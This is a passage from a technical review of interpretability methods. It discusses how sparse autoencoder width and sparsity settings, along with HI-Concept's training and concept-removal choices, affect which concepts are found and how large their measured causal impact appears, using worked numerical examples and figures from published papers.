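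For example, suppose that runs with K = 32 share 80% of their concepts with one another, 78% with runs at K = 16 and 50% with runs at K = 64. If runs at K = 16 and K = 64 also agree well with others at the same K, halving K from 32 makes little difference but doubling it changes the concepts. If the concepts lost at K = 64 are rare but clear, the larger neighbourhood has probably averaged them away. If a concept appears only at K = 16 and its examples are near-duplicates, a few odd inputs probably define it.

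The test requires twelve fits. Zhao and colleagues needed 227 seconds to fit HI-Concept to BERT on film reviews and 2,242 seconds on AG-News, using one older graphics card. At that speed, the test would take about 45 minutes for the reviews and seven and a half hours for the news articles.

The same approach works for a kernel width or a minimum cluster size. For a kernel width, the user can count how many held-out inputs move into or out of the region when σ halves or doubles. For clusters, the comparison should include the unclustered inputs, since two runs can agree perfectly on the few inputs that both cluster.

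## Width and sparsity of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two main settings, width and L0. Width is the number of features in its dictionary, which corresponds to m in other explainers but is usually in the thousands. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Width limits how many features the SAE can distinguish, and L0 limits how many it can use at once to rebuild an activation.

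### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation vector x from the chosen layer and processes it in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step is the encoder. It takes the inner product of x with one direction per feature, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The numbers in f are the concept scores. The decoder then multiplies each feature's decoder vector by its score and adds up the results, together with a second bias, to get the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

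loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. Many SAEs also have a term that revives dead features, which are never active.

In early SAEs, σ set negative numbers to zero, and the penalty was the sum of the scores. This penalty also shrinks scores needed to reconstruct the activation. Suppose an activation contains an amount a of a single feature whose decoder vector has length 1. Training then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so the score f is too small by λ/2.

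Newer versions control how many features are active instead of how large their scores are. For example, suppose that an encoder with four features produces 5, 3, 2 and 0.5 for one input and 1.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for another:

| Version | Rule | First input keeps | Second input keeps | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 2 | The two highest on each input | 5, 3 | 1.5, 0.4 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, K = 2 | The four highest in the batch of two | 5, 3, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
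| JumpReLU | Whatever exceeds each feature's threshold (here 1, 1, 2.5 and 1) | 5, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

TopK always keeps K scores, even if the smallest is close to zero. BatchTopK lets complicated inputs have more active features than simple ones. After training, it switches to one fixed threshold for all features, so the result for an input no longer depends on the rest of the batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features.

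With TopK and BatchTopK, the user sets L0 directly. With JumpReLU, L0 depends on the penalty weight λ, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that reaching a particular L0 takes a lot of tuning. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes λ and trains JumpReLU SAEs towards a target L0.

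### What happens when L0 is wrong

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which implies that any low enough L0 is acceptable and that the user is only trading accuracy for sparsity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this assumption on synthetic activations with known true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test had five true features at right angles to one another in a 20-dimensional space. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and there were no other correlations. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. They then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and its vectors for the other four features each gained a positive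 component of the first. When the correlations were negative, the vectors gained a negative component instead. At an L0 below 1.7, the SAE's features barely resembled the true ones.

In a language model, a feature for French poetry could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two subjects rarely occur together.

A larger test had 50 true features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the true features exactly. In the SAE with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, and those for the most common true features were especially bad. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then gave the correct dictionary the same limit of five active features and compared the two on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary, so selecting by reconstruction error at that L0 would have favored the incorrect dictionary.

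Mixing lowers the error because a mixed feature can partly make up for one that the SAE cannot also activate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two true features, A and B, whose vectors have length 1. A is present alone in 40% of inputs, both are present in another 40%, and the rest contain neither. The SAE can activate only one feature per input. When both are present, the correct dictionary can rebuild A but not B, which leaves a squared error of 1 on those inputs and 0.4 on average. If the SAE's vector for A instead tilts towards B, with six parts A to four parts B, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when A is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present. The average error is then 0.15, less than half that of the correct dictionary.

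They also prove that when some inputs contain more true features than the SAE may activate, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. The proof assumes an SAE without biases, in which adding a small positive amount of another feature always reduces the error, so it doesn't explain the negative mixing in the five-feature test or the absence of mixing when the features were uncorrelated. The reason may be the decoder bias, which adds an average amount of every feature to each reconstruction. A negative component of B can then correct the total on inputs where B is rarer than average.

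With an L0 of 18, the SAE in the larger test also mixed features, although many were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer no proof for this case, but a likely cause is that many different dictionaries fit equally well when the SAE can activate more features than it needs. For example, suppose the true features are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The vectors (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) are both wrong, but an SAE that can always activate both can rebuild any positive combination of A and B perfectly. A is about 1.04 times the first vector plus 0.21 times the second. If the SAE could activate only one feature when A is alone, it could no longer rebuild A with these vectors, but it still could with the correct dictionary.

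Setting L0 too low does more lasting damage than setting it too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many features remained wrong. A user who has to guess the right L0 should therefore start with a high one.

### Estimating the right L0

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors. If the true features are at right angles to one another, a correct dictionary has an average of 0. Mixing features makes the decoder vectors more similar. For example, if two of them each gain a component of 0.3 from the same true feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

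In the test with 50 features, the proxy was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap. For an SAE with 25 features, the minimum was near 7.6, the L0 of the 25 most common true features. The best L0 therefore depends on the width, and a user who changes the width should check L0 again.

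For language models, they compared the proxy with sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a labelled property from a handful of SAE features. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0, using three seeds for each value and more than 100 probing tasks. On Llama, the proxy had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it fell steeply as L0 increased from low values, then stayed almost flat over a long range that included its minimum. On both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, where the proxy stopped falling steeply. Most of the published SAEs that they looked up have an L0 below 100.

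The evidence for the proxy is weaker at high L0, where the proxy agrees less closely with probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and alongside probing where labels exist. They tested only a few layers and considered only features that are single directions. On synthetic data, the minimum of the proxy's curve marks the right L0, but on Gemma they rely on the curve's bend, which a user has to judge by eye.

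The proxy also cannot detect a modest number of near-duplicate features. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, so 10,000 pairs with a cosine of 0.9 would add less than 0.00002 to the average.

The best L0 may also differ between features. On layer 12 of Gemma, some features appeared purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold.

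### Splitting and absorption

Widening an SAE often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an SAE that had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A wider SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Feature splitting can reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but the training objective can reward it even when there are none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two clusters. For penalty weights up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two. A user who finds several narrow features therefore still has to check whether the network treats them differently.

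Absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should activate. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use the example of animals and birds. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and a quarter of those mention a bird. A dictionary with a complete "animal" feature and a separate "bird" feature activates 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 features per input. The SAE can instead add the animal direction to the bird feature and leave "animal" inactive whenever there is a bird. The reconstruction is the same, but the average falls to 0.20, so any pressure towards sparsity favours this solution. The top examples of the "animal" feature would all still be animals, so they would not show that the feature misses every bird.

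The example with A and B has the same structure, since B never occurs without A. One feature for A alone and another for A and B together would reduce the error to zero with at most one active feature per input, so absorption can occur even when the reconstruction is perfect.

*A is for Absorption* (2024), which Chanin co-wrote, studied absorption using the first letters of words. Some features that seemed to track a letter failed to activate on some words beginning with it, while another feature carried the information. Tuning the settings helped only partly, and no SAE identified first letters as well as a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same task to measure both absorption and splitting. It measures absorption by counting the cases in which the features selected for a letter fail to detect it. To measure splitting, it checks whether adding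 another feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Both measurements need labelled examples, because a feature's activations alone don't show which inputs it misses.

### Whether any width is the right one

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs of different widths on layer 8 of GPT-2. The table shows five of them.

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
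| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Reconstruction error falls with every increase in width, so it doesn't identify a natural stopping point. To find out what the extra features do, Leask and colleagues added features from a wider SAE to a narrower one, a method they call stitching. A feature that lowers the error supplies something the narrower SAE lacked, while one that raises it overlaps with existing features and should replace them instead. A cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the narrower SAE was a fair sign that a feature was new.

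By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest SAE (43%) were missing from the narrowest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrowest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Some of the 657 might have appeared in another SAE of width 768 trained with a different seed, since changing the seed alone changes many features. But the narrowest SAE reconstructed activations worse when the 657 features were active, so it was missing real information.

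Wide SAEs have the opposite problem of combining features that could stay separate. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A wider SAE can instead have nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. It is sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the SAE with 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the features of a wide SAE are not simply sums of a few features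 from a narrow one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise trying several widths on the task at hand. They don't offer a rule for choosing a width, and they studied only two language models.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea of a true L0, which assumes a definite set of true features. The synthetic test with 25 features suggests one way they could be compatible, since each width may have its own best L0 even if no width is best.

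### Whether the settings depend on the purpose

Different tasks can favour different values of L0. In *A is for Absorption*, the cleanest first-letter features appeared at an L0 of 25–50 in one comparison and 50–100 in another, well below the roughly 200 that was best for sparse probing on Gemma and Llama. The tasks, layers and SAEs all differ, so both findings could be right, but someone studying first-letter features would have little reason to choose 200.

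The best sparsity can depend on the measure, even within one task. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE features of texts to adjust estimates of causal effects for confounders. It compared SAEs with 128 features, of which 8, 16, 32 or 64 were active at a time. Greater sparsity generally made the estimates more accurate and allowed more of the data to be kept, but the confidence intervals contained the true effect more often with less sparsity. The paper advises choosing the sparsity based on the measure that matters most to the user.

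He and colleagues treat L0 and width as a trade-off in their SAEs for the Qwen3 language models. For the smallest model, they released SAEs with widths of 16,000 and 65,000 at L0 values of 80 and 160. Raising L0 hardly changed the share of variance explained, but it generally improved the model's performance when running on the reconstructed activations. On attention layers, the wider SAEs preserved performance less reliably, and He and colleagues suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause.

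Offering several settings is sensible when the maker of an SAE can't foresee its use. But it doesn't address Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's objection that the features are wrong below a certain L0. If all the available settings produce mixed features, users can't avoid them by choosing a different setting. Reconstruction may not reveal the problem either. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, the type of SAE with the best reconstruction didn't have the best features.

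### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a criterion that covers width and L0 together. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to another person. The message includes the decoder, but the sender transmits it only once, so its length hardly matters when there are many activations to send. For each active feature, the sender has to transmit its score and its position in the dictionary. With B bits per score and a width of D, and leaving out the decoder, the average description length of an activation is at most about

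L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, a width of 25,000 and 7 bits per score, the description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the ordinary SAE's, although the comparison is not quite fair because the ordinary SAE loses some information.

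To choose an SAE, the user first sets the largest acceptable error and trains SAEs of various widths and L0 values that meet it. The user then rounds the scores as coarsely as the error limit allows, calculates how many bits each SAE needs based on how often each score occurs, and picks the SAE that needs the fewest.

On handwritten digits, the SAE that gave the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs with the same error had features that looked like whole digits, while narrower, denser ones had small fragments. The strokes are the most useful explanation of the three because the same stroke can occur in several digits.

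The criterion can also limit unnecessary splitting. Suppose that features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can represent them with two features or split them into three: A alone, B alone, and both together. Splitting always lowers L0, but it doesn't always save bits:

| Inputs with both A and B | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
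| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The third feature is worth having only when A and B occur together often enough.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for a given width. It compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and at a fixed width the error changes with L0. The user's error limit would then largely determine the L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training a range of SAEs can take a lot of compute. Their experiment used images of digits, which are much simpler than a language model's activations.

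### Two cases from current practice

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, used BatchTopK SAEs to study networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They compared expansion factors (the SAE's width divided by the number of units in the layer) of 8, 16 and 32. The narrowest SAE had broad features that were hard to interpret. The widest split its features and had many more dead ones. They chose 16 as the best balance between reconstruction, active features and ease of interpretation.

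The main setup keeps K at 32. If all three SAEs used this value, the comparison can't show whether the widest one did badly because of its width or because 32 active features were too few for it. Trying two or three values of K at each width would help separate these explanations.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their SAEs were four times as wide as the layer, and they chose the penalty weight that brought the average number of active features closest to a target of 50. On the network OpenVLA, this left between 41 and about 50 of 16,384 features active.

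The rule needed changes in other experiments. On a physical robot controlled by the network π0.5, all activations shared an offset that made up 88–95% of their length. No penalty weight gave about fifty active features until the researchers subtracted the average activation. When they ran π0.5 in simulation, in four of six cases the weight that came closest to the target gave a worse reconstruction than predicting the average activation. They set the weights separately there, which left 66 features active in one part of the network and 125 in another. For a third network, they aimed for about 80 active features.

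They also tested the features directly. A feature received a name only if the named concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and the name had to meet the same standard in held-out runs of the robot. Passing this test is better evidence than an L0 near 50 that a feature is not a mixture of concepts. But the test protects only weakly against absorption, because a feature had to be active in only 5% of the cases where its concept was true. A feature named "gripper closing" could therefore be inactive 95% of the times the gripper closed.

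## How settings change a concept's apparent causal effect

A concept can predict a network's output without influencing it. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, the published version of the HI-Concept preprint) gives the example of a review that calls a film a "hot mess". "Hot" often appears next to "mess" in negative reviews, so an explainer may return a concept about hot weather as a reason for a negative classification. If the network relies only on "mess", deleting the weather concept won't change its predictions.

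An explainer that only has to reproduce the predictions can use either feature, because both carry the same information. Impact is meant to distinguish the two features. It is the change in the predicted probabilities when the user sets a concept's score to zero. But measured impact also depends on the number of concepts, the threshold and how the user removes the concept.

### How HI-Concept rewards impact

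HI-Concept keeps the structure of ConceptSHAP and trains it to minimise

loss = prediction term + regulariser + λₑ × auto-encoding term + λ_c × causal term

- The prediction term is the cross-entropy between the network's predicted probabilities and the surrogate's.
- The regulariser is the one from ConceptSHAP.
- The auto-encoding term is the mean squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
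- The causal term is minus the total absolute change in the surrogate's probabilities when training sets randomly chosen concepts to zero. Minimising it makes the change as large as possible.

Zhao and colleagues recommend removing each concept with a probability of 0.2. They add the causal term only halfway through training, after the surrogate has learned to match the network. From then on, they update the concept vectors but freeze the mapping g, so that the surrogate can still rebuild the activations and g doesn't learn to respond too strongly whenever a concept is missing.

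The weight λ_c sets how much recovering accuracy the user trades for impact. Zhao and colleagues report that a higher λ_c usually raises impact and lowers recovering accuracy. They used 1 everywhere except for BERT on the IMDB film reviews, where they used 3. In that run, their method had a higher impact than ConceptSHAP (0.099 compared with 0.050) but a lower recovering accuracy (92.97% compared with 95.84%). They don't give results for several values of λ_c on the same data, so a user has to measure how steep the trade-off is.

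### Results and ablations

The table shows results for BERT on AG-News, including versions of HI-Concept with one term left out. Accuracy change is the average change in recovering accuracy, in percentage points, when one concept is removed.

| Method | Recovering accuracy | Average impact | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 86.83% | 0.028 | 7.15 |
| ConceptSHAP | 93.46% | 0.025 | 4.44 |
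| HI-Concept | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54 |
| without the causal term | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95 |
| without the auto-encoding term | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11 |
| without the regulariser | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23 |
| without the prediction term | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41 |

The caption of the paper's ablation table gives the dataset as IMDB, but this is probably a mistake. The main text gives it as AG-News, and the figures for the full method match the AG-News results exactly.

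HI-Concept has more than twice the impact of ConceptSHAP, but Zhao and colleagues ran ConceptSHAP with a threshold of β = 0.3 and their own method with 0.1. At a higher threshold, a concept counts as absent from more inputs, and removing an absent concept changes nothing. The ablations suggest that the difference in thresholds explains little of the gap in impact. Without the causal term, HI-Concept has an impact of 0.029, close to ConceptSHAP's 0.025, even though its threshold was presumably still 0.1. The lower threshold may have contributed more to HI-Concept's higher recovering accuracy than to its higher impact. All these figures come from single runs.

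The version without the prediction term has the largest accuracy change, but its surrogate's predictions differ from BERT's on about a third of the articles. The version's average impact is modest, so small changes in probability must have flipped many predictions, as happens when classes are nearly tied. A large accuracy change can therefore come from a poor surrogate, so it is hard to interpret without the recovering accuracy.

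Accuracy change also measures only the size of the change, so a concept counts as influential even if removing it improves the surrogate. For T5 on IMDB, the published paper reports a recovering accuracy of 0.00% for ConceptSHAP and an accuracy change of 20.21 points. Since accuracy can't fall below zero, removing concepts could only have raised it. The preprint reports a recovering accuracy of 60.20% with the same accuracy change, so one of the two recovering accuracies may be an error.

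Zhao and colleagues also tested whether HI-Concept handles confounding better. They used the synthetic images of Yeh and colleagues, in which five of 15 shapes determine the labels, and paired each of these five with an irrelevant shape. The irrelevant shape appeared with probability p if its relevant partner was present and with probability 1 − p if it was absent. They linked the remaining five shapes to the paired irrelevant shapes in the same way.

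| p | Impact, ConceptSHAP | Impact, HI-Concept | Accuracy change, ConceptSHAP | Accuracy change, HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.038 | 0.084 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.069 | 0.123 | 6.0 | 12.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that HI-Concept helps most when confounding is strong. Its lead grew as confounding increased, but it was already ahead at p = 0.5, where the shapes are uncorrelated and there is no confounding. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something else, most likely that its training rewards impact directly. Counting how many of its concepts matched the five relevant shapes would have been a better test, but they show a few example concepts and don't report that count.

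### How settings move the average

Suppose an explainer returns five concepts, each with an impact of 0.10. If the user asks for ten concepts and the surrogate doesn't use the extra five, the average impact falls from 0.10 to 0.05, although the five useful concepts work exactly as before. Filtering out the unused concepts restores the average to 0.10.

This dilution complicates the comparison on AG-News. The most influential ConceptSHAP concept had an impact of 0.134, slightly more than HI-Concept's best at 0.130. If the reported averages cover all ten concepts, the other nine average about 0.013 for ConceptSHAP and 0.050 for HI-Concept. HI-Concept's higher average would then come from having more influential concepts. Zhao and colleagues filter out concepts with an impact close to zero, but it is unclear whether they did so for the baselines. If not, filtering could explain part of the gap.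 Listing the impact of every concept avoids the problem.

Averaging over inputs can hide an effect in the same way. Le Bail and colleagues distinguish a concept's global effect, averaged over all inputs, from its conditional effect, averaged only over inputs where the concept is active. If a concept is active on 2% of inputs and removing it flips the prediction for half of them, its conditional flip rate is 50% and its global flip rate is 1%. A second concept that is active on every input and flips 5% of predictions would rank above the first by global effect but below it by conditional effect.

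Raising the threshold β leaves a concept active only where it is strongest, which tends to raise its conditional effect and lower its global effect. The conditional effect is also less certain for rare concepts, because it is estimated from fewer inputs. In a test set of 500 inputs, a concept active on 2% of them is active on only ten.

The number of classes can also change the scale. If a prediction moves entirely from one class to another, two probabilities change by 1. Averaging the absolute changes over the classes gives an impact of 1 with two classes but 0.5 with four. Zhao and colleagues' formula does not make clear whether they average this way, so their IMDB and AG-News figures may not be comparable. Le Bail and colleagues use half the sum of the absolute changes, which gives 1 in both cases.

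### Redundant and fragile concepts

A larger m may also split a concept into two copies. Suppose that the surrogate gives an article a 0.9 probability of being about sport with the sports concept and 0.1 without it, so the concept's impact on that probability is 0.8. After a split, the impact of each copy depends on how g combines them:

| How g uses the two copies | Impact of removing one | Impact of removing both |
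|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each copy contributes half | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both copies are necessary | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The network is the same in every row. A user who looked only at single removals could conclude that sport doesn't matter, or that there are two indispensable sports concepts. The Shapley value is 0.4 per copy in all three cases.

Le Bail and colleagues found signs of redundancy in an ordinary SAE trained on Pythia-1B's activations for AG-News. They assigned each feature to the class on which it was most active, then removed increasing shares of each class's features. At first, accuracy fell less than it did with *ClassifSAE*, their own type of SAE, but once they had removed all of a class's features, it was about equally low with both. Individual features of the ordinary SAE looked less important partly because other features could substitute for them.

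A method that optimises impact is at particular risk of making both copies necessary, because every copy then looks essential. HI-Concept's results for T5 on AG-News may be an example. Zhao and colleagues added its concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. Recovering accuracy was 0% with up to five concepts, 49.7% with six and 99.5% with seven. In a separate test, removing a single concept changed it by 72 points on average.

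Guessing among the four topics would be right about 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 0% suggests that the surrogate wasn't outputting topic names. T5 can output any word, and Zhao and colleagues count every word that isn't a class name as "Other". It seems more likely that an incomplete set of concepts produces activations T5 can't use than that T5 needs six or seven separate features to recognise a sports article.

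### What to put in a removed concept's place

Zhao and colleagues set the concept's score to zero. A user could instead replace it with its average over the dataset or with the score from another randomly chosen input. To see how much this choice matters, suppose that the probability of a class equals a concept's score. Concept A scores 0.4 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the rest, while concept B scores 0 on half and 1 on the rest.

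| Replacement | Impact of A | Impact of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score from a random input | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Replacing a concept's score with zero makes the concepts look equally important, because A's constant 0.4 counts as part of its effect. The other replacements measure only the effect of variation in the score, which is usually what someone wants to know when asking why the network treats two inputs differently.

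The average can itself be unrealistic, since B never scores 0.5. Random replacement uses only scores that occur, but it needs several draws per input to give a stable estimate. Nobody seems to have compared the three replacements on the same concept explainer, so researchers should report which one they used and ideally give results for two.

For ConceptSHAP, the measured effect of removing a concept also depends on whether it is removed before or after the rescaling step. With scores of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, removing the third concept after rescaling leaves 0.6, 0 and 0. Removing it before rescaling gives 1, 0 and 0, so the measured change also includes the first concept's increase from 0.6 to 1.

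### Removal through the surrogate or the network

Zhao and colleagues compare the surrogate's predictions with and without the concept, so the result measures the concept's effect on the surrogate. Suppose the network gives a class a probability of 0.9, the full surrogate gives 0.7 and the surrogate without the concept gives 0.5. The concept's impact is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Comparing 0.5 with the network's 0.9 would give 0.4, half of which is reconstruction error.

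To measure the effect on the network more directly, the user can subtract the concept's contribution from the original activation and pass the result through the upper part of the network, ψ. With an SAE, the contribution is the feature's score times its decoder vector. With a non-linear g, it is the difference between g's reconstructions with and without the concept. This keeps the part of the activation that the explainer failed to reconstruct, so the effect is measured as a change from the network's actual prediction.

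Subtracting everything that lies along a concept vector is simpler, but it also affects overlapping concepts. If two vectors of length 1 are 60 degrees apart and the activation points exactly along the second, removing the first lowers the second's score from 1 to 0.75. Part of the effect measured for the first concept may therefore come from the second. Redundancy also remains a problem, because the network can still use the same information encoded along another direction.

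### Objections to measuring impact by deletion

HI-Concept trains its concepts to have a high impact, so reporting a high impact as evidence for them is partly circular. Zhao and colleagues can reply that they measure impact on test data, which shows that the effect isn't limited to the training examples. They also report recovering accuracy, which, when high, shows that the surrogate's impact didn't come from departing from the network's predictions, as it seems to have done without the prediction term.

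Neither reply covers what happens after a concept is removed. Two surrogates can match the network on every complete input and still give different outputs when a concept is missing. Zhao and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the method should be an assistive tool and that users shouldn't accept its explanations as ground truth.

Their later study with people gives more independent evidence. Participants tried to guess how BERT would classify 100 news articles. They were right 72.5% of the time without help, 68.5% with ConceptSHAP and 80.5% with HI-Concept. Only four people took part, all PhD students, and they saw HI-Concept's explanations last, after seeing the same articles twice. Practice may have helped them, although it didn't prevent the drop with ConceptSHAP.

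The other main objection is that deletion can create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of altering activations, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution. One of them was replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, which caused a shift even before any feature was removed.

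Using real scores from other inputs doesn't guarantee realistic activations either. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps can produce points outside any region except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

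Unusual activations can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. In a small network built by Grant and colleagues, one unit computes a + b − c − d from four activations and outputs zero if the result is negative. Natural examples of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit outputs zero for all of them. To turn a class B example into class A, they add the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B example becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5.

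The network now predicts A, as intended, but only because the intervention activates a unit that no natural example activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activations back into the region spanned by the natural A examples, the prediction no longer changed. They added a direction, but subtracting a concept can also activate a normally inactive unit.

A departure is harmless if later layers are insensitive to the direction in which the activation moved, because the prediction doesn't change. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting departures that affect later layers and testing each intervention in different contexts, because a change that is harmless in one context can alter the prediction in another. They also reduced the departures by adding a training term that pulls altered activations towards natural ones with the same intended properties. On synthetic data, this cut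 the distance between the natural and altered distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that smaller departures lower the risk of misleading results but don't eliminate it.

### Comparing HI-Concept with sparse autoencoders

Le Bail and colleagues compared HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP with an ordinary SAE and *ClassifSAE*. *ClassifSAE* learns an SAE together with a classifier that reproduces the network's predictions, and penalises features active on more than 10% of inputs. The table gives the conditional flip rate for four of their seven models, averaged over concepts and datasets.

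| Model | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | Ordinary SAE | *ClassifSAE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.6% | 29.7% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-J | 2.9% | 26.2% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 16.4% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 17.6% |

HI-Concept led on six of the seven models, but both SAEs beat it on Llama. Le Bail and colleagues expected HI-Concept to do well because its training objective includes a stand-in for this measure. These results are averages, and flip rates varied widely between datasets. With BERT, HI-Concept's flip rate was 53.0% on AG-News but 1.7% on a set of offensive tweets, where *ClassifSAE* reached 10.3%.

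The ranking on Llama might change with the global measure. HI-Concept's concepts were active on 61% of texts there, compared with 42% for the ordinary SAE and 10% for *ClassifSAE*. Multiplying these shares by the conditional flip rates gives rough global rates of 4.5%, 6.7% and 1.8%, respectively, which would move *ClassifSAE* from first place to last. These are estimates, because the product of averages can differ from the true rate.

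High impact didn't make the concepts more coherent. To measure coherence, Le Bail and colleagues used a separate language model to score the similarity in meaning between texts that activate the same concept. HI-Concept scored lower than ConceptSHAP on all seven models. *ClassifSAE* scored highest on six of them, and ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher on the seventh, Llama.

### Changing the text instead of the activations

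Editing the input avoids unnatural activations, as long as the edited text is natural. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what the reviewer said about the food, service, ambience or noise and leaving everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in total. The reference effect is the difference between a network's predictions for a review and its edited version, and the closer an explainer's estimate is to this effect, the better.

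Changing the food from bad to good raised a BERT model's predicted star rating by 1.90 on average. People's ratings of the same kinds of text rose by 1.84.

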